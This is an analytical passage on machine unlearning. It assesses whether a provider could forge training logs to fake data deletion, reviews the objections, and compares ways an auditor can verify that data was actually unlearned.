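Thudi and colleagues multiply the two probabilities to get a bound for one step, then raise it to a power to cover every step of every log. They conclude that D′ forges D, with tolerance 2ε, with probability at least

((1 − σ²/(bε²))(1 − (σ²/(bε²))^n))^(mα)

Here m is the largest number of steps in a log, and α is the number of different logs that training on D could produce. The σ² in this formula is the largest total variance at any of the weights in those logs.

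The table gives the bound for σ² = 1, ε = 0.1, n = 60, m = 100 and α = 1, which means a single log of 100 steps:

| Minibatch size b | σ²/(bε²) | Bound for one step | Bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | about 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | about 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | about 0.99 |

With minibatches of 1,000, which are already large, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Forging may still be likely, because the bound is only a minimum and Chebyshev's inequality is very loose. If the model had one weight and its updates followed a bell curve, D′ would almost certainly contain a good enough substitute at all 100 steps. The updates would typically differ from their average by only about 0.03, while the tolerance, 2ε, is 0.2.

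With minibatches of a million, the guarantee is strong, but D′ would then need 60 million examples. The tolerance is also very loose at that size, because the verifier accepts errors up to 0.2 while the updates typically differ from their average by about 0.001 (σ divided by the square root of b). Almost any minibatch would pass in place of any other, so the verifier learns almost nothing from the list of minibatches in the log. With a stricter tolerance of ε = 0.001, the same 99 percent guarantee would require minibatches of ten billion examples.

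The assumption that α = 1 also matters. It fits a provider with one log, but a forging map has to cover every possible log. If D has 60 minibatches and training can use them in any order, with repeats, there are 60^100 possible logs of 100 steps, a number with 178 digits. If α is that large, the bound is practically zero even for minibatches of a million examples.

### Whether the probabilities can be multiplied

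Multiplying probabilities in this way requires the steps to be independent. Thudi and colleagues give no argument that they are, and in practice they can't be. If D has 60 minibatches, a log of 100 steps has to reuse some of them, and Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) note in *The Measure of Deception* that reuse is typical of this kind of training. The substitutes for all the steps also have to come from the same n minibatches of D′.

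Part of this is easy to repair, because the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' separate chances of failing, whether or not the steps are independent. With minibatches of a million, each step fails with probability at most about 0.0001, so all 100 steps succeed with probability at least about 0.99, as before.

The probability for a single step relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which applies here only if the weights don't depend on the minibatch whose update the provider is about to calculate. This is true the first time the provider uses a minibatch. By the second epoch, the weights have adapted to it, and its gradient will usually be smaller than the gradient of new data from the same source. The average update for new data is then the wrong comparison, and adding up the chances of failure across steps doesn't correct this.

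A repaired proof would have to show that the average gradient of a large minibatch is close to μ at all the weights training could reach, not only at weights chosen in advance. This is true in the limit if the gradients vary smoothly and the weights stay within a bounded region, which are reasonable conditions for many networks. So the qualitative result, that forging becomes possible as minibatches grow without limit, probably still holds. But for training that lasts more than one epoch, the formula doesn't follow from the published proof.

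The theorem also assumes that D and D′ are independent samples, whereas in unlearning the retained data is the original data with a few examples missing. The overlap probably makes forging easier, because a substitute minibatch can share most of its examples with the original. But the theorem doesn't cover that case, so the evidence for forging there has to come from experiments.

### What the theorem establishes

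From this bound, Thudi and colleagues derive a more general result. Suppose a provider can choose the minibatch size and draw unlimited new examples from a source in which no particular example has a positive probability. Then, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of some larger dataset that an entirely separate dataset can forge. The result applies to the larger dataset and does not specify how much data the provider would have to add.

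Suliman and colleagues correctly read this as a result about the limit as minibatches grow without bound, and they point out that nobody can sample indefinitely. They also mention that there are only finitely many digital images of a given size. Strictly speaking, the assumption that every example has zero probability therefore fails for image data.

A result of this kind can still be enough for an argument about definitions, because a definition meant to apply to every dataset fails if it gives contradictory answers for even one. Thudi and colleagues reason this way when they conclude that unlearning is not well-defined over the logs of minibatch training.

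But we can infer little from such cases about how easily a provider could forge the log of an ordinary model at ordinary settings. Thudi and colleagues go too far when they say that logs carry no information about which dataset the provider used. They prove this only for datasets that are forgeable at the verifier's tolerance, and they admit they haven't shown what those datasets look like.

### The experiment

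To show that forging is practical, Thudi and colleagues tested it on LeNet5, a small image classifier, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. In each trial, they took a training step on a minibatch that included a randomly chosen example, then looked for a minibatch that excluded the example but gave nearly the same weights. They measured the distance between the two sets of weights, which is the verification error before any contribution from hardware.

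With minibatches of 1,000 examples, the error was near 10⁻⁶ across 100 trials. Drawing on more of the dataset reduced it only slightly, but the error fell by several orders of magnitude as minibatches grew towards 1,000, then more slowly. The researchers say the trend resembles 1/b, where b is the minibatch size, in line with their theory. But in the test of minibatch size, they put the error with large minibatches at about 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure they report elsewhere for minibatches of 1,000, and they don't explain the difference.

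They also restricted the substitutes to a pool of 1,000 of the dataset's 60,000 digits, and the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. If a verifier accepted errors of that size, a provider could claim to have used only those 1,000 digits.

A distance of 10⁻⁶ does not by itself show whether a verifier would accept it. At the researchers' learning rate of 0.01, an average gradient of length 0.01 moves the weights by only 10⁻⁴, so an error of nearly 10⁻⁴ would be about as large as the update itself. The natural comparison is with the errors that honest repetition produces on real hardware. Suliman and colleagues, who dispute that existing forgeries would pass, fault the paper for not making this comparison.

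The experiment also tested single steps, not whole logs. An example normally appears once per epoch, so removing it from the log of a 100-epoch run requires 100 good substitutes. If each attempt independently had a 99 percent chance of success, all 100 would succeed only 37 percent of the time. A larger forget set affects many more steps. Sixty examples scattered at random over 60 minibatches would fall in about 38 of them each epoch.

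The results are good evidence that, for a small network with large minibatches, very different sets of examples can produce similar updates. Thudi and colleagues present them as a starting point and suggest testing other kinds of data, such as text. They also accept that a particular check might catch their forgeries, and that a verifier could then reasonably keep using it. But they expect an arms race between better forgeries and better checks.

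### What the argument means for approximate unlearning

For approximate unlearning, Thudi and colleagues conclude that definitions based on the outcome are ill-defined. Such a definition counts data as unlearned whenever training on the retained data could have produced the provider's model. If the retained data can forge the original data, the original model already meets this definition, so the provider could satisfy it without changing any weights.

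This is a strong objection to the standard that Cao and Yang used, which requires only that retraining could have produced the system. Bourtoule and colleagues had already noted that different datasets can lead to the same weights. The forging argument gives a reason to expect this in more than a few odd cases, at least when the minibatches are large and the verifier is tolerant.

The forging argument is a weaker objection to comparing a model with one that somebody has actually retrained. Even if some possible run ends at the original weights, those weights are no closer to the ones the actual run produced. A provider that has done nothing will still measure a large distance between the two models. An unchanged model therefore doesn't automatically pass this test, though the test has other weaknesses.

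Thudi and colleagues argue that forging also defeats definitions that compare distributions, though these are harder to dismiss. They say a provider could choose minibatches from the retained data with probabilities that make the distribution of checkpoints match the original. In the example of Ana, Ben and Carla, doing nothing gives final weights of 3, 6 and 4.5 with equal probability. A provider could reproduce this distribution without Ana's example by using Ben's 4 twice in a third of its runs.

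But the original procedure never used the same example twice, so this provider would have switched to a different training algorithm. The Toronto definition compares unlearning with the same algorithm run on the retained data, so doing nothing still doesn't count as unlearning. The argument does show that a definition has to specify the algorithm completely, including how it selects minibatches, because otherwise a provider could make almost any distribution count as the result of retraining.

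Thudi and colleagues describe certified removal in two conflicting ways. They first list Guo and colleagues' method among those that define unlearning by the weights, and say that their own findings invalidate all such approaches. Later they grant that certified methods have rigorous guarantees, as long as someone verifies that the provider used the certified algorithm. The later description is more accurate, because Guo and colleagues' guarantee compares the distributions of two procedures.

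### What it means for exact unlearning

Thudi and colleagues accept that exact unlearning, including SISA, is well-defined as a procedure. If the provider carries it out correctly, the deleted data has no influence on the new weights, and forging doesn't change that.

Forging undermines a provider's ability to prove that it has unlearned a user's data. Suppose a user asks a provider that uses SISA to delete a photograph. An honest provider retrains the affected constituent model and can show a training log in which the photograph never appears. A dishonest provider might keep the old constituent model and show a forged log that also omits the photograph. If both logs are valid within the verifier's tolerance, the verifier can't tell from them which provider retrained.

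SISA reduces the computation needed to unlearn data honestly, so providers have less reason to cheat, but it doesn't make the log stronger evidence of unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues had left open whether anyone could verify unlearning when the provider might cheat. Thudi and colleagues answer that a verifier who has only a log cannot do so in general.

A verifier who had kept a copy of the old model could compare it with the new one. Retraining would almost certainly produce different weights, so identical weights would give the verifier reason to doubt a provider's claim to have retrained. The argument is strongest when the verifier never saw the old model, or when the provider claims that it never used the data.

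Thudi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to claims that particular data caused a model's behaviour. If several sets of examples could account for the same updates, a log doesn't prove that particular examples made a model biased, or that a particular dataset made it accurate. They conclude that such claims need further assumptions about how the provider trained the model.

### A property of the algorithm

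Thudi and colleagues argue that if neither weights nor logs define unlearning, only the algorithm can. They compare unlearning with differential privacy, which is also a property of algorithms and not of their outputs.

Suppose a clinic announces that 42 of its patients have a certain disease. If it always publishes the true count, anyone who knows which of the other patients have the disease can work out whether one particular person has it. If it adds random noise to the count, they can't be sure. Either method can produce 42, so nobody can tell from the number alone whether the clinic protected its patients. They would also need to know how the clinic arrived at it.

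The same weights can come from a provider that retrained without the forget set or from one that did nothing. Asking whether the weights themselves have unlearned the data therefore makes no more sense than asking whether the number 42 is private. The Toronto definition already treated unlearning as a property of a procedure. The forging argument gives another reason to do so, which applies to logs as well as weights.

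Forging also bears directly on privacy. If two datasets are forgeable, a provider can plausibly deny having used a particular example, and an outsider who sees the log has less reason to conclude that it did. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a training run that can be forged this way may leak little about individual examples, because each update is close to the average over the whole data source. They distinguish this from differential privacy, since forging adds no noise and depends on how far large minibatches average out the differences between examples. A forged log shows only that some other data could account for the weights, even if honest training on that data would almost never have produced them.

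According to Thudi and colleagues, an auditor therefore needs to establish that the procedure really removes the effect of the data, and needs evidence from the provider that it carried the procedure out correctly. A mathematical proof can establish that the procedure works, as it can for differential privacy, but not what a provider did on its own computers. For that, they suggest verifiable computation, which lets one party prove that it ran a given calculation. Later work such as *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences of this kind against known forging methods. Thudi and colleagues warn that such a proof wouldn't be enough by itself, because a provider could carry out a real calculation on forged minibatches, so an auditor would also need some control over where the data came from.

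## Objections to the forging argument

Thudi and colleagues showed that a substitute minibatch can come close to the original update, but they didn't compare the remaining error with the errors in an honest provider's log. *Data Forging Is Harder than You Think* (Suliman, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison on several kinds of hardware and found that the forging errors were orders of magnitude larger. It concluded that a verifier could easily detect existing forgeries. If that holds generally, a training log is much better evidence of unlearning than the forging argument implies.

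### Forging errors and honest errors

Suliman and colleagues presented a longer version of the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. They logged the training of four networks: a small one for income records, LeNet for handwritten digits, a larger classifier for CIFAR-10, and a transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) for film reviews. They then repeated the logged steps ten times and recorded the largest error. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, it was never more than about 10⁻⁶. For LeNet, it depended on the graphics processor (GPU) and on whether the software could pick the fastest version of each calculation:

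| Verifier's GPU | Software setting | Largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the provider's | Fastest version | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Different model | Fastest version | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Same model as the provider's | Reproducible operations only | 0 |
| Different model | Reproducible operations only | about 10⁻⁶ |

Lower precision made honest errors larger. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps fewer significant digits, the error for LeNet reached 6.6 × 10⁻⁵.

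Suliman and colleagues then used the Toronto group's random search to forge steps from these logs. When the search had to replace a whole minibatch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error with 32-bit numbers, and about 100 times with bfloat16. A provider that needs to remove only one example can keep the rest of the minibatch, which allows a closer match. In that case, the forging error ranged from about ten times the honest error to nearly 100,000 times, but with bfloat16 and minibatches of 100 it was sometimes no larger than the honest error.

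Much of this variation depends on how well the network has learned the example. If the network already classifies it confidently, the gradient is small, and the provider can swap in another well-learned example with little effect. Early in training the gradient is large, and the search found no good substitute. An example used in every epoch is also used early in training, so a forger has to replace it at those steps too.

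That only helps a verifier who checks the forged steps. Suppose a record appears once in each of 100 epochs, and the verifier repeats a random 1 percent of the training steps. The chance of checking at least one of the 100 forged steps is about 63 percent. If training passes through the data only once, as is common when pretraining language models, the chance is 1 percent. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that proving which data a model learned from requires repeating every step, which may be impossible for large transformers trained on web-scale data.

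The verifier also has to choose a tolerance, and the errors in honest logs vary considerably with the hardware. A verifier who sees errors of 10⁻⁸ on their own GPU and sets the tolerance there would reject an honest log from a different GPU. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept the honest log, but also any forgery as close as those Thudi and colleagues reported for LeNet. But such close forgeries may be hard to produce. When Suliman and colleagues replaced whole minibatches on the same kind of network, the errors were at least about 10⁻⁴.

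Any tolerance above zero also allows another kind of fake log that doesn't require matching gradients. The provider invents checkpoints that are closer together than the tolerance and claims a tiny learning rate, so almost any data seems to account for each step. If the starting and final weights are a distance of 1 apart and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, the log needs at least a million steps. Suliman and colleagues note that the provider would have to know the tolerance in advance, and that the learning rate might look suspicious.

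These measurements are strong evidence against the attacks researchers have tried, but they don't rule out better ones. Thudi and colleagues left open how much error a verifier should accept and said the answer probably depends on the case.

### Exact substitutes

A verifier who accepted no error would reject every approximate forgery. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues give conditions that a verifier can efficiently check on a logged checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other set of examples could have produced exactly the same weights at that step. They held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including some that the Toronto method had classed as forgeable. The researchers attribute the disagreement to details that earlier definitions left unspecified, and warn that arguments about forging depend on numerical precision.

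If no example's gradient is a weighted sum of the other examples' gradients, two different minibatches can't have the same average gradient, which rules out exact forging by swapping one for the other. LeNet has 61,706 weights, more than the 60,000 digits in MNIST's training set, so the digits' gradients could all be independent in this sense. Minibatches with approximately the same average gradient could still exist.

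Zero tolerance is realistic only if the verifier can reproduce the calculation exactly. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta's group argues that this is possible with the original random seeds, software and hardware. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that exact reproduction is possible on matching GPUs, and they accept that it may be worth demanding for medical models. They consider it unrealistic in general because the original hardware may not be available. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes a way to control differences between the provider's GPU and the auditor's, which would make strict checks possible more often.

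Baluta and colleagues also found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably. This growth would expose a forged log if the verifier repeated the whole run exactly, but it doesn't help a verifier who restarts from each logged checkpoint.

Errors don't always grow, either. Dixit and colleagues prove that if the loss is bowl-shaped and the steps are small enough, replacing an example with one whose gradient stays close to the original's leaves the final weights almost unchanged. By contrast, in their one-weight model whose loss has two valleys, replacing the first of 20 examples, −0.5, with 0.2 sends the weight towards 2 instead of −2. Honest retraining can change a model just as drastically, which gives a provider that wants to keep its current model another reason to cheat.

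A provider might also invent examples instead of searching its dataset. Suliman and colleagues prove that this can't work in a fully connected network when each minibatch has only one example with an ordinary class label. With larger minibatches it can. For b images of d pixels each and a first hidden layer of h units, infinitely many exact substitutes exist if

d × b > h × (d + b)

The left side is the number of pixel values the provider can adjust, and the right side is the number of equations that keep the gradient fixed. Of these equations, h × b keep each hidden unit's input from each image unchanged, and h × d keep the first layer's gradient unchanged. For 32 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each and 8 hidden units, there are 25,088 adjustable values and 6,528 equations. With 100 hidden units, the condition requires at least 115 images. The condition never holds if the layer has as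 many units as the image has pixels, though other substitutes might exist.

Suliman and colleagues built such a substitute for 32 images of digits, with an error of about 10⁻⁷. But the method doesn't ensure that the results are valid images, whose pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding the pixels would change the gradient again. They know of no efficient way to find valid substitutes and suspect that it may be infeasible even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. A verifier who inspects the data could therefore reject an invented minibatch even if its gradient matches almost perfectly.

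### How rare substitutes are

Suitable substitutes may also be too rare for a provider to find. In *The Measure of Deception* (2025), Dixit and colleagues fix the weights w and the example x* to be removed. They define the forging set as every possible example x that satisfies

distance between the gradient for x and the gradient for x* ≤ ε

They then ask how much of the space of possible examples this set fills. The simplest case is linear regression, which predicts a label y as a weighted sum w·x of the features x. Its gradient is (w·x − y)x, the prediction error times the features. If the weights are (1, 0), an example with features (2, 1) and label 1 has a prediction of 2 and an error of 1, so its gradient is (2, 1). An example with features (4, 2) and label 3.5 has a prediction of 4 and an error of 0.5, so its gradient is also (2, 1).

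Only examples whose features are a multiple of (2, 1) can substitute exactly for the original example, and each multiple needs one particular label. The exact substitutes therefore lie on curves, which have no volume. If the model also adds a constant, called a bias, to every prediction, only the original example matches exactly.

A tolerance above zero thickens the curves. Suppose there are d features, the feature vectors lie in a ball of radius R, and the labels lie between −R and R. The forging set then fills at most this fraction of the region:

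d/(d − 1) × ε/R²

For d = 100, ε = 0.001 and R = 10, the bound is about one part in 100,000. When ε is small compared with the original gradient, a sharper bound shrinks in proportion to ε^d. Dixit and colleagues prove similar bounds for networks with one hidden layer, but these include a factor that counts the possible combinations of active units. With 100 hidden units and at least as many features, that factor is 2^100, or about 10^30, which makes the simpler bound useless at realistic tolerances.

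For a broad class of smooth models, they prove a bound proportional to ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the tolerance, d is the number of features, and r limits the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on its gradient. For a 784-pixel image and r = 700, reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by a factor of 10^84. If r = 783, it reduces the bound only tenfold. They calculate that r is 2 for linear regression, but acknowledge that r may be difficult to control in general and that, for a fixed ε, the bound can grow without limit as d increases.

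If the data has a smooth probability density and the forging set is small, a random draw is unlikely to produce a substitute. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would need highly atypical data, which statistical tests on the claimed minibatches could in principle detect.

This doesn't follow for a provider that searches a large real dataset. Any finite dataset also has zero volume, so a bound on volume can't determine whether the dataset contains a substitute. A smooth density gives exact repeats a probability of zero, which excludes cases such as Ana's and Ben's identical photographs or a news story copied across websites. Text is made of discrete tokens, so it has no such density unless one first represents it as continuous numbers.

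Dixit and colleagues extend their bounds to minibatches and report that, as ε falls, the forging set still shrinks at the same rate. But a provider can choose 1,000 of MNIST's digits in more than 10^2,200 ways, so even very rare substitutes could exist in large numbers. As a rough illustration, suppose that gradients vary independently in k directions and that a random minibatch has a one in ten chance of matching in each, so it matches in all of them with probability 10^(−k). The dataset would probably contain a match if k were 1,000, but not if gradients varied in all 61,706 of LeNet's dimensions. Finding a match by random search would be infeasible even at k = 20, which would require about 10^20 attempts.

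Substitutes are also common when the model has learned the original example well. If an example's gradient is shorter than ε/2, any other example with a gradient that short can replace it. The bounds for linear regression and one-layer networks assume that the original gradient isn't zero, and the sharper versions also require ε to be small relative to that gradient. These conditions may fail for many examples late in training, which is consistent with Suliman and colleagues' observation that forging was easier when the loss was low.

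Testing for atypical data wouldn't catch a provider that uses only real examples from the retained data. Counting how often each example appears may work better. Many providers shuffle the data so that every example appears exactly once per epoch. If such a provider replaces Ana's photograph with Ben's, Ben's appears twice in that epoch. The provider could explain the repeat by claiming it drew each minibatch at random from the full dataset, so counting works only if the verifier knows which sampling rule the provider used.

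### Certified removal and the algorithm behind it

Certified removal avoids part of the forging argument because it compares distributions of models. If retraining would produce the original weights only once in 10^50 runs, a provider that always keeps those weights does not meet the definition, even if it can forge a valid log. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms for Machine Unlearning* proposes algorithms that provide this kind of guarantee for minibatch training.

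Thudi and colleagues reply that someone still has to verify that the provider ran the certified algorithm. The method of Guo and colleagues for linear classifiers shows why. Before training, the provider adds a random vector b to the gradient of the loss, and training ends where the sum is zero. Suppose the provider then ignores a deletion request. A verifier who calculates the gradient on the retained data will get −(b + Δ), where Δ is the deleted example's share of the gradient, instead of the −b expected from an honest retraining with noise b.

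The verifier doesn't know b, so b + Δ may look like an ordinary random draw. Let the noise have standard deviation σ and Δ have length σ. Along the direction of Δ, the apparent noise then follows a bell curve centred on 0 if the provider retrained and on σ if it did nothing. A value of 0.8σ is quite likely in either case. But with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the guarantee allows a leftover gradient of only about 0.23σ, so a provider that did nothing has broken the guarantee without leaving clear evidence in the weights.

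The Toronto reply is correct because one model provides too little information about the distribution it came from, and this would be true even if nobody could forge a training log. The objection refutes the claim that all approximate definitions of unlearning are incoherent, but it doesn't give an outsider a way to check whether a provider has met one of them.

### Whether anyone is harmed

Suppose the same weights could have arisen without Ana's photograph. She loses very little when the provider keeps them if Ben contributed an identical photograph and still consents to its use, because honest retraining on Ben's copy could leave the model with everything it had learned from hers.

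The argument is much weaker when the data is unique. Suppose a model can recite Ana's phone number, and some unlikely sequence of minibatches without her number could have produced the same weights. Anyone who asks the model for her number can still get it. Ana cares about what the model reveals, and another possible training history doesn't change that.

Thudi and colleagues see a possible privacy benefit in plausible deniability, which they expect to become more likely as minibatches grow. But even if a provider can plausibly deny using someone's data, others may still have strong reason to believe it did. Suppose a set of weights arises in one training run in 100 with Ana's photograph and one in a billion without it. The provider can truthfully say that the weights could have arisen either way, but anyone who sees them should still raise their odds that it used the photograph by a factor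 of ten million. Such deniability mainly protects the provider from an accusation. Thudi and colleagues leave the privacy implications to later research.

Even actually retraining a model without the deleted records may not prevent all harm. *Forget Unlearning* shows that when people delete data in response to a published model, the remaining records can carry information about the deleted ones. For example, if a model exposes someone and several of her relatives withdraw their data as a result, their absence from the remaining data may reveal something about her. A model may therefore still harm someone even if it could have been produced without their record.

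Erasure also matters for reasons apart from harm. Suliman and colleagues distinguish between limiting harm by restricting the use of personal data altogether and limiting it by guaranteeing that the use causes no undue harm. Differential privacy takes the second approach, while a training log is meant to show which data a provider used. If Ana has withdrawn consent and the provider still relies on what it learned from her photograph, it doesn't answer her complaint by showing that other data might have had the same effect. Similarly, a clinic that promised to shred a patient's file has broken its promise if it keeps a copy, even if nobody reads it.

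European law gives some support to both views. None of the grounds for erasure in Article 17 requires the person to prove harm, which supports treating erasure as a duty. But the right covers only personal data, so if a regulator finds that a model's weights contain none, the provider has a reasonable case for keeping the weights. In copyright disputes, a model's training history matters more directly. In a talk about her work, Baluta proposed that courts use tests for unforgeable training steps to settle whether companies trained on artists' work without permission. Such a test could show that only certain images could have produced a logged update, but the court would first need a genuine log.

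### What is left of the argument

Despite these objections, a model's weights do not determine which data produced them. Duplicate examples are enough to establish this, and the minibatches that Suliman and colleagues constructed show that even very different inputs can have almost the same effect on a network. Standards that count data as unlearned whenever retraining without it could have produced the model therefore fail, even if forging is rare or difficult. Definitions that compare the distributions of fully specified procedures remain coherent.

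The practical claim that providers can easily fake a log is much less well supported. Existing forgeries usually fail when the verifier knows the hardware, uses 32-bit numbers and repeats the affected steps. They are more likely to pass if the provider trained with large minibatches or low-precision numbers, or if the verifier checks few steps or sets a loose tolerance. For the verifier to rely on a log, the provider would need to commit to the hardware, the number format and the rule for choosing minibatches before training.

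## What evidence an auditor can use

The evidence that a provider has unlearned data depends on the auditor's access. Some auditors can only query the deployed model, while others can examine a training log. If the provider hands over its code, random seeds and training data, the auditor can repeat the work.

### Testing the model's answers

The easiest evidence to get is the model's output on the forget set. The auditor can check how often the model still labels those examples correctly, or run a membership inference test. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can pass such tests without unlearning anything.

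Passing an audit therefore shows only that the provider returns the answers the auditor hoped for. Failing isn't conclusive either. When Zhou and colleagues honestly retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers without a tenth of the training data, the classifiers still failed a strong membership test in about 8 percent of audits.

Checking accuracy took less than a second. The membership test took 1.6 seconds, after nearly six hours of training 16 shadow models. Output tests make sense as a first screen because they can expose a provider that ignored the deletion request and didn't try to hide it.

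### Comparing the model before and after

Zhou and colleagues instead propose examining a model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes from its input and passes to the next. Their auditor runs the old and new models on the same examples and compares the representations. The auditor needs both models, the forget set, an equal number of retained examples, and some reference examples, but doesn't need to see the weights or the training log.

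For each example, the auditor measures four changes between the old model and the new one:

1. how many of the layer's active units are different;
2. how far the representation has turned, treated as an arrow in space;
3. how many of its ten nearest neighbours among the reference examples are different;
4. how far it has fallen in a ranking of examples by their similarity to the nearest reference example of the same class.

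Any further training changes the representations of all the data, so a large change alone is not proof of unlearning. The auditor subtracts the average change for the retained examples from the average change for the forget set. To see how large this gap could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the labels "forget" and "retained" 1,000 times and recalculates the gap each time. The provider passes if at least two of the four gaps exceed a threshold that they should exceed by chance no more than 5 percent of the time.

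The researchers tried this on three image datasets, using full retraining, SISA and four approximate methods to remove either a whole class (or one person's face) or a random tenth of the training examples. On average, the test accepted 98.9 percent of the runs that removed a class and 94.9 percent of those that removed individual examples. It rejected more than 99 percent of the submissions in which only the model's answers had changed.

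The test can also tell some kinds of change apart. The researchers trained the old model further on the forget set with the correct labels, which strengthens what it had learned. The test correctly rejected about 97 percent of the results for classes and 93 percent for individual examples.

However, the 98.9 and 94.9 percent figures are the rates at which the test accepted a model after someone had applied one of six unlearning methods, four of which have no guarantee of matching retraining. The figures therefore don't measure how well the test recognises complete unlearning. For SCRUB, one of those four methods, the test accepted the removal of individual examples about 95 percent of the time, although Hayes and colleagues had found that a per-example attack could still detect deleted data in models unlearned with SCRUB.

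In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues retrained models without only part of the forget set and then audited the whole request:

| Share of the request carried out | Pass rate, removing a class | Pass rate, removing individual examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 25 percent | 6.8 percent | 3.7 percent |
| 75 percent | 84.2 percent | 64.7 percent |
| All | 99.6 percent | 96.1 percent |

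A provider that went on using a quarter of the data would usually pass.

So an auditor can infer little from a pass about a procedure they haven't seen. A pass is good evidence that the model was changed in a way that affected the forget set more than similar data. Retraining has that effect, but so do several methods that need less computation. The test never compares the new model with a retrained one, let alone with the whole distribution that the Toronto definition requires.

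A provider might also try to fool the test. Zhou and colleagues argue that this would take at least as much work as honest unlearning, because the provider would first need a properly unlearned model to imitate. But the provider only has to push two of the four measures past a threshold, which may not require imitating any particular model. The researchers didn't run the test against a provider that was trying to fool it, and they assume that the auditor gets faithful access to the model that the provider submits.

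The test also doesn't work when someone asks for a single photograph to be removed. With one deleted and one retained example, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so the auditor can't rule out chance at the 5 percent level. The main experiments on CIFAR-10 removed 5,000 images at a time.

The computation takes only about 4.4 seconds on one GPU, but the auditor has to hold the old model and the data that somebody wanted erased.

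### Auditing the algorithm

Thudi and colleagues argue that unlearning is a property of the algorithm. If so, an auditor could run the algorithm many times and look for signs that it fails. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo do this in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) to test a claimed value of ε, which in certified removal limits how far unlearned models may differ from retrained ones.

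In the simplest version, the auditor prepares two groups of images and tosses a coin to choose one. The algorithm trains a model on that group and the retained data, then unlearns the group. The auditor looks at the finished model and guesses which group it unlearned.

With perfect unlearning, the auditor would be right half the time. If the algorithm meets its guarantee with δ = 0, each possible result is within a factor of e^ε of a model retrained without either group. The two possible results are therefore within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other, which limits the auditor's success rate:

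chance of a correct guess ≤ e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε))

If ε is 0.5, an auditor can expect to be right in at most about 73 percent of games. An auditor who is right 90 percent of the time over a very long series of games has shown that ε is at least ½ ln 9, or about 1.1.

The real audit uses more groups. In each run, the auditor trains on a random half of them, unlearns that half, and guesses which groups the model had seen. The auditor may abstain when unsure. The researchers use the number of correct guesses to calculate a lower bound on ε with 95 percent confidence. They assume the auditor knows the starting weights and the order of the training data.

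On CIFAR-100, methods without a valid guarantee did badly:

| Method | Lower bound on ε, random forget set | Lower bound on ε, forget set from mostly separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step with added noise | 142.5 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on the retained data | 81.5 | 84 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |

At ε = 10, probabilities can differ by a factor of about 22,000, so a method whose ε is at least 80 has practically no guarantee. The result for the Newton step is the most useful for an auditor. The method has a mathematical proof, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which a deep network doesn't have, so a provider could cite it in good faith and still be wrong about its own model.

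Raising the loss on the forget set gave a bound of 79.5 on CIFAR-100 with a random forget set, but only 0.17 on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method's result on one dataset holds for another.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited a method that limits the size of the weights and adds noise at each step. Its guarantee does hold for deep networks. The audit's lower bound stayed near zero even when they set the method's claimed ε to 100,000, which permits almost any difference from retraining. A low bound is therefore consistent with good unlearning but doesn't confirm it.

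The noisy method's result differs from the others partly because the audit was designed differently. For the noisy method, the auditor used six groups of 750 images, so there were only 20 ways to choose half the groups. By the researchers' formula, an auditor who guessed perfectly in all 100 runs could have reported a bound of only about 3.2. For the methods in the table, the auditor chose 3,000 of 4,500 single images to guess about, which allows far higher bounds. The near-zero result shows that this auditor couldn't identify the groups, but it can't be compared directly with the 142.5.

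The audit was somewhat tighter on two simple problems with bowl-shaped losses, where it gave lower bounds of about 1 and 11 for a claimed ε of 100.

For the noisy method, the auditor needed 50 practice runs for each of the 20 combinations and another 100 runs for the audit, a total of 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning for one setting. The methods in the table needed about 60. A regulator could run such an audit once for a widely used algorithm, but not for every deletion. Even a perfect audit of an algorithm would not show whether the provider ran it when Ana asked for her photograph to be removed.

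### Repeating the training of one shard

For a particular deletion, the auditor can repeat the retraining, which takes much less computation with SISA. In the earlier example, the system has 600,000 examples in 20 shards, and the photograph to be deleted is in slice 8 of the 10 slices in shard 13. The provider claims to have retrained constituent 13. The auditor removes the photograph from the shard's 30,000 records, trains on the other 29,999 and compares the resulting weights with the provider's.

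The comparison is meaningful only if the provider fixed certain things before it knew about the request:

- which shard and slice each record belongs to;
- the order in which training uses the examples, or a rule that generates it;
- the random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices, such as how training crops the images;
- the training settings, software, hardware and number format.

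With the seeds and the order fixed, differences between machines should be the only remaining source of error.

Fixing the order of the training examples removes most of a forger's freedom. A provider that can choose its own minibatches of 32 from the 29,999 examples has more than 10^107 possibilities at every step, whereas a fixed order makes it use the 938 minibatches that order produces per epoch. The provider must also be unable to choose the seed after the deletion request, because otherwise it could try seeds until it found an order that suited the forgery.

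If the weights match, the auditor knows, without trusting the provider's log, that training on these records in this order produces this constituent model. It might be practical for the provider to adopt the weights that the auditor calculated. This would avoid arguments about rounding errors, which grow over a long training run.

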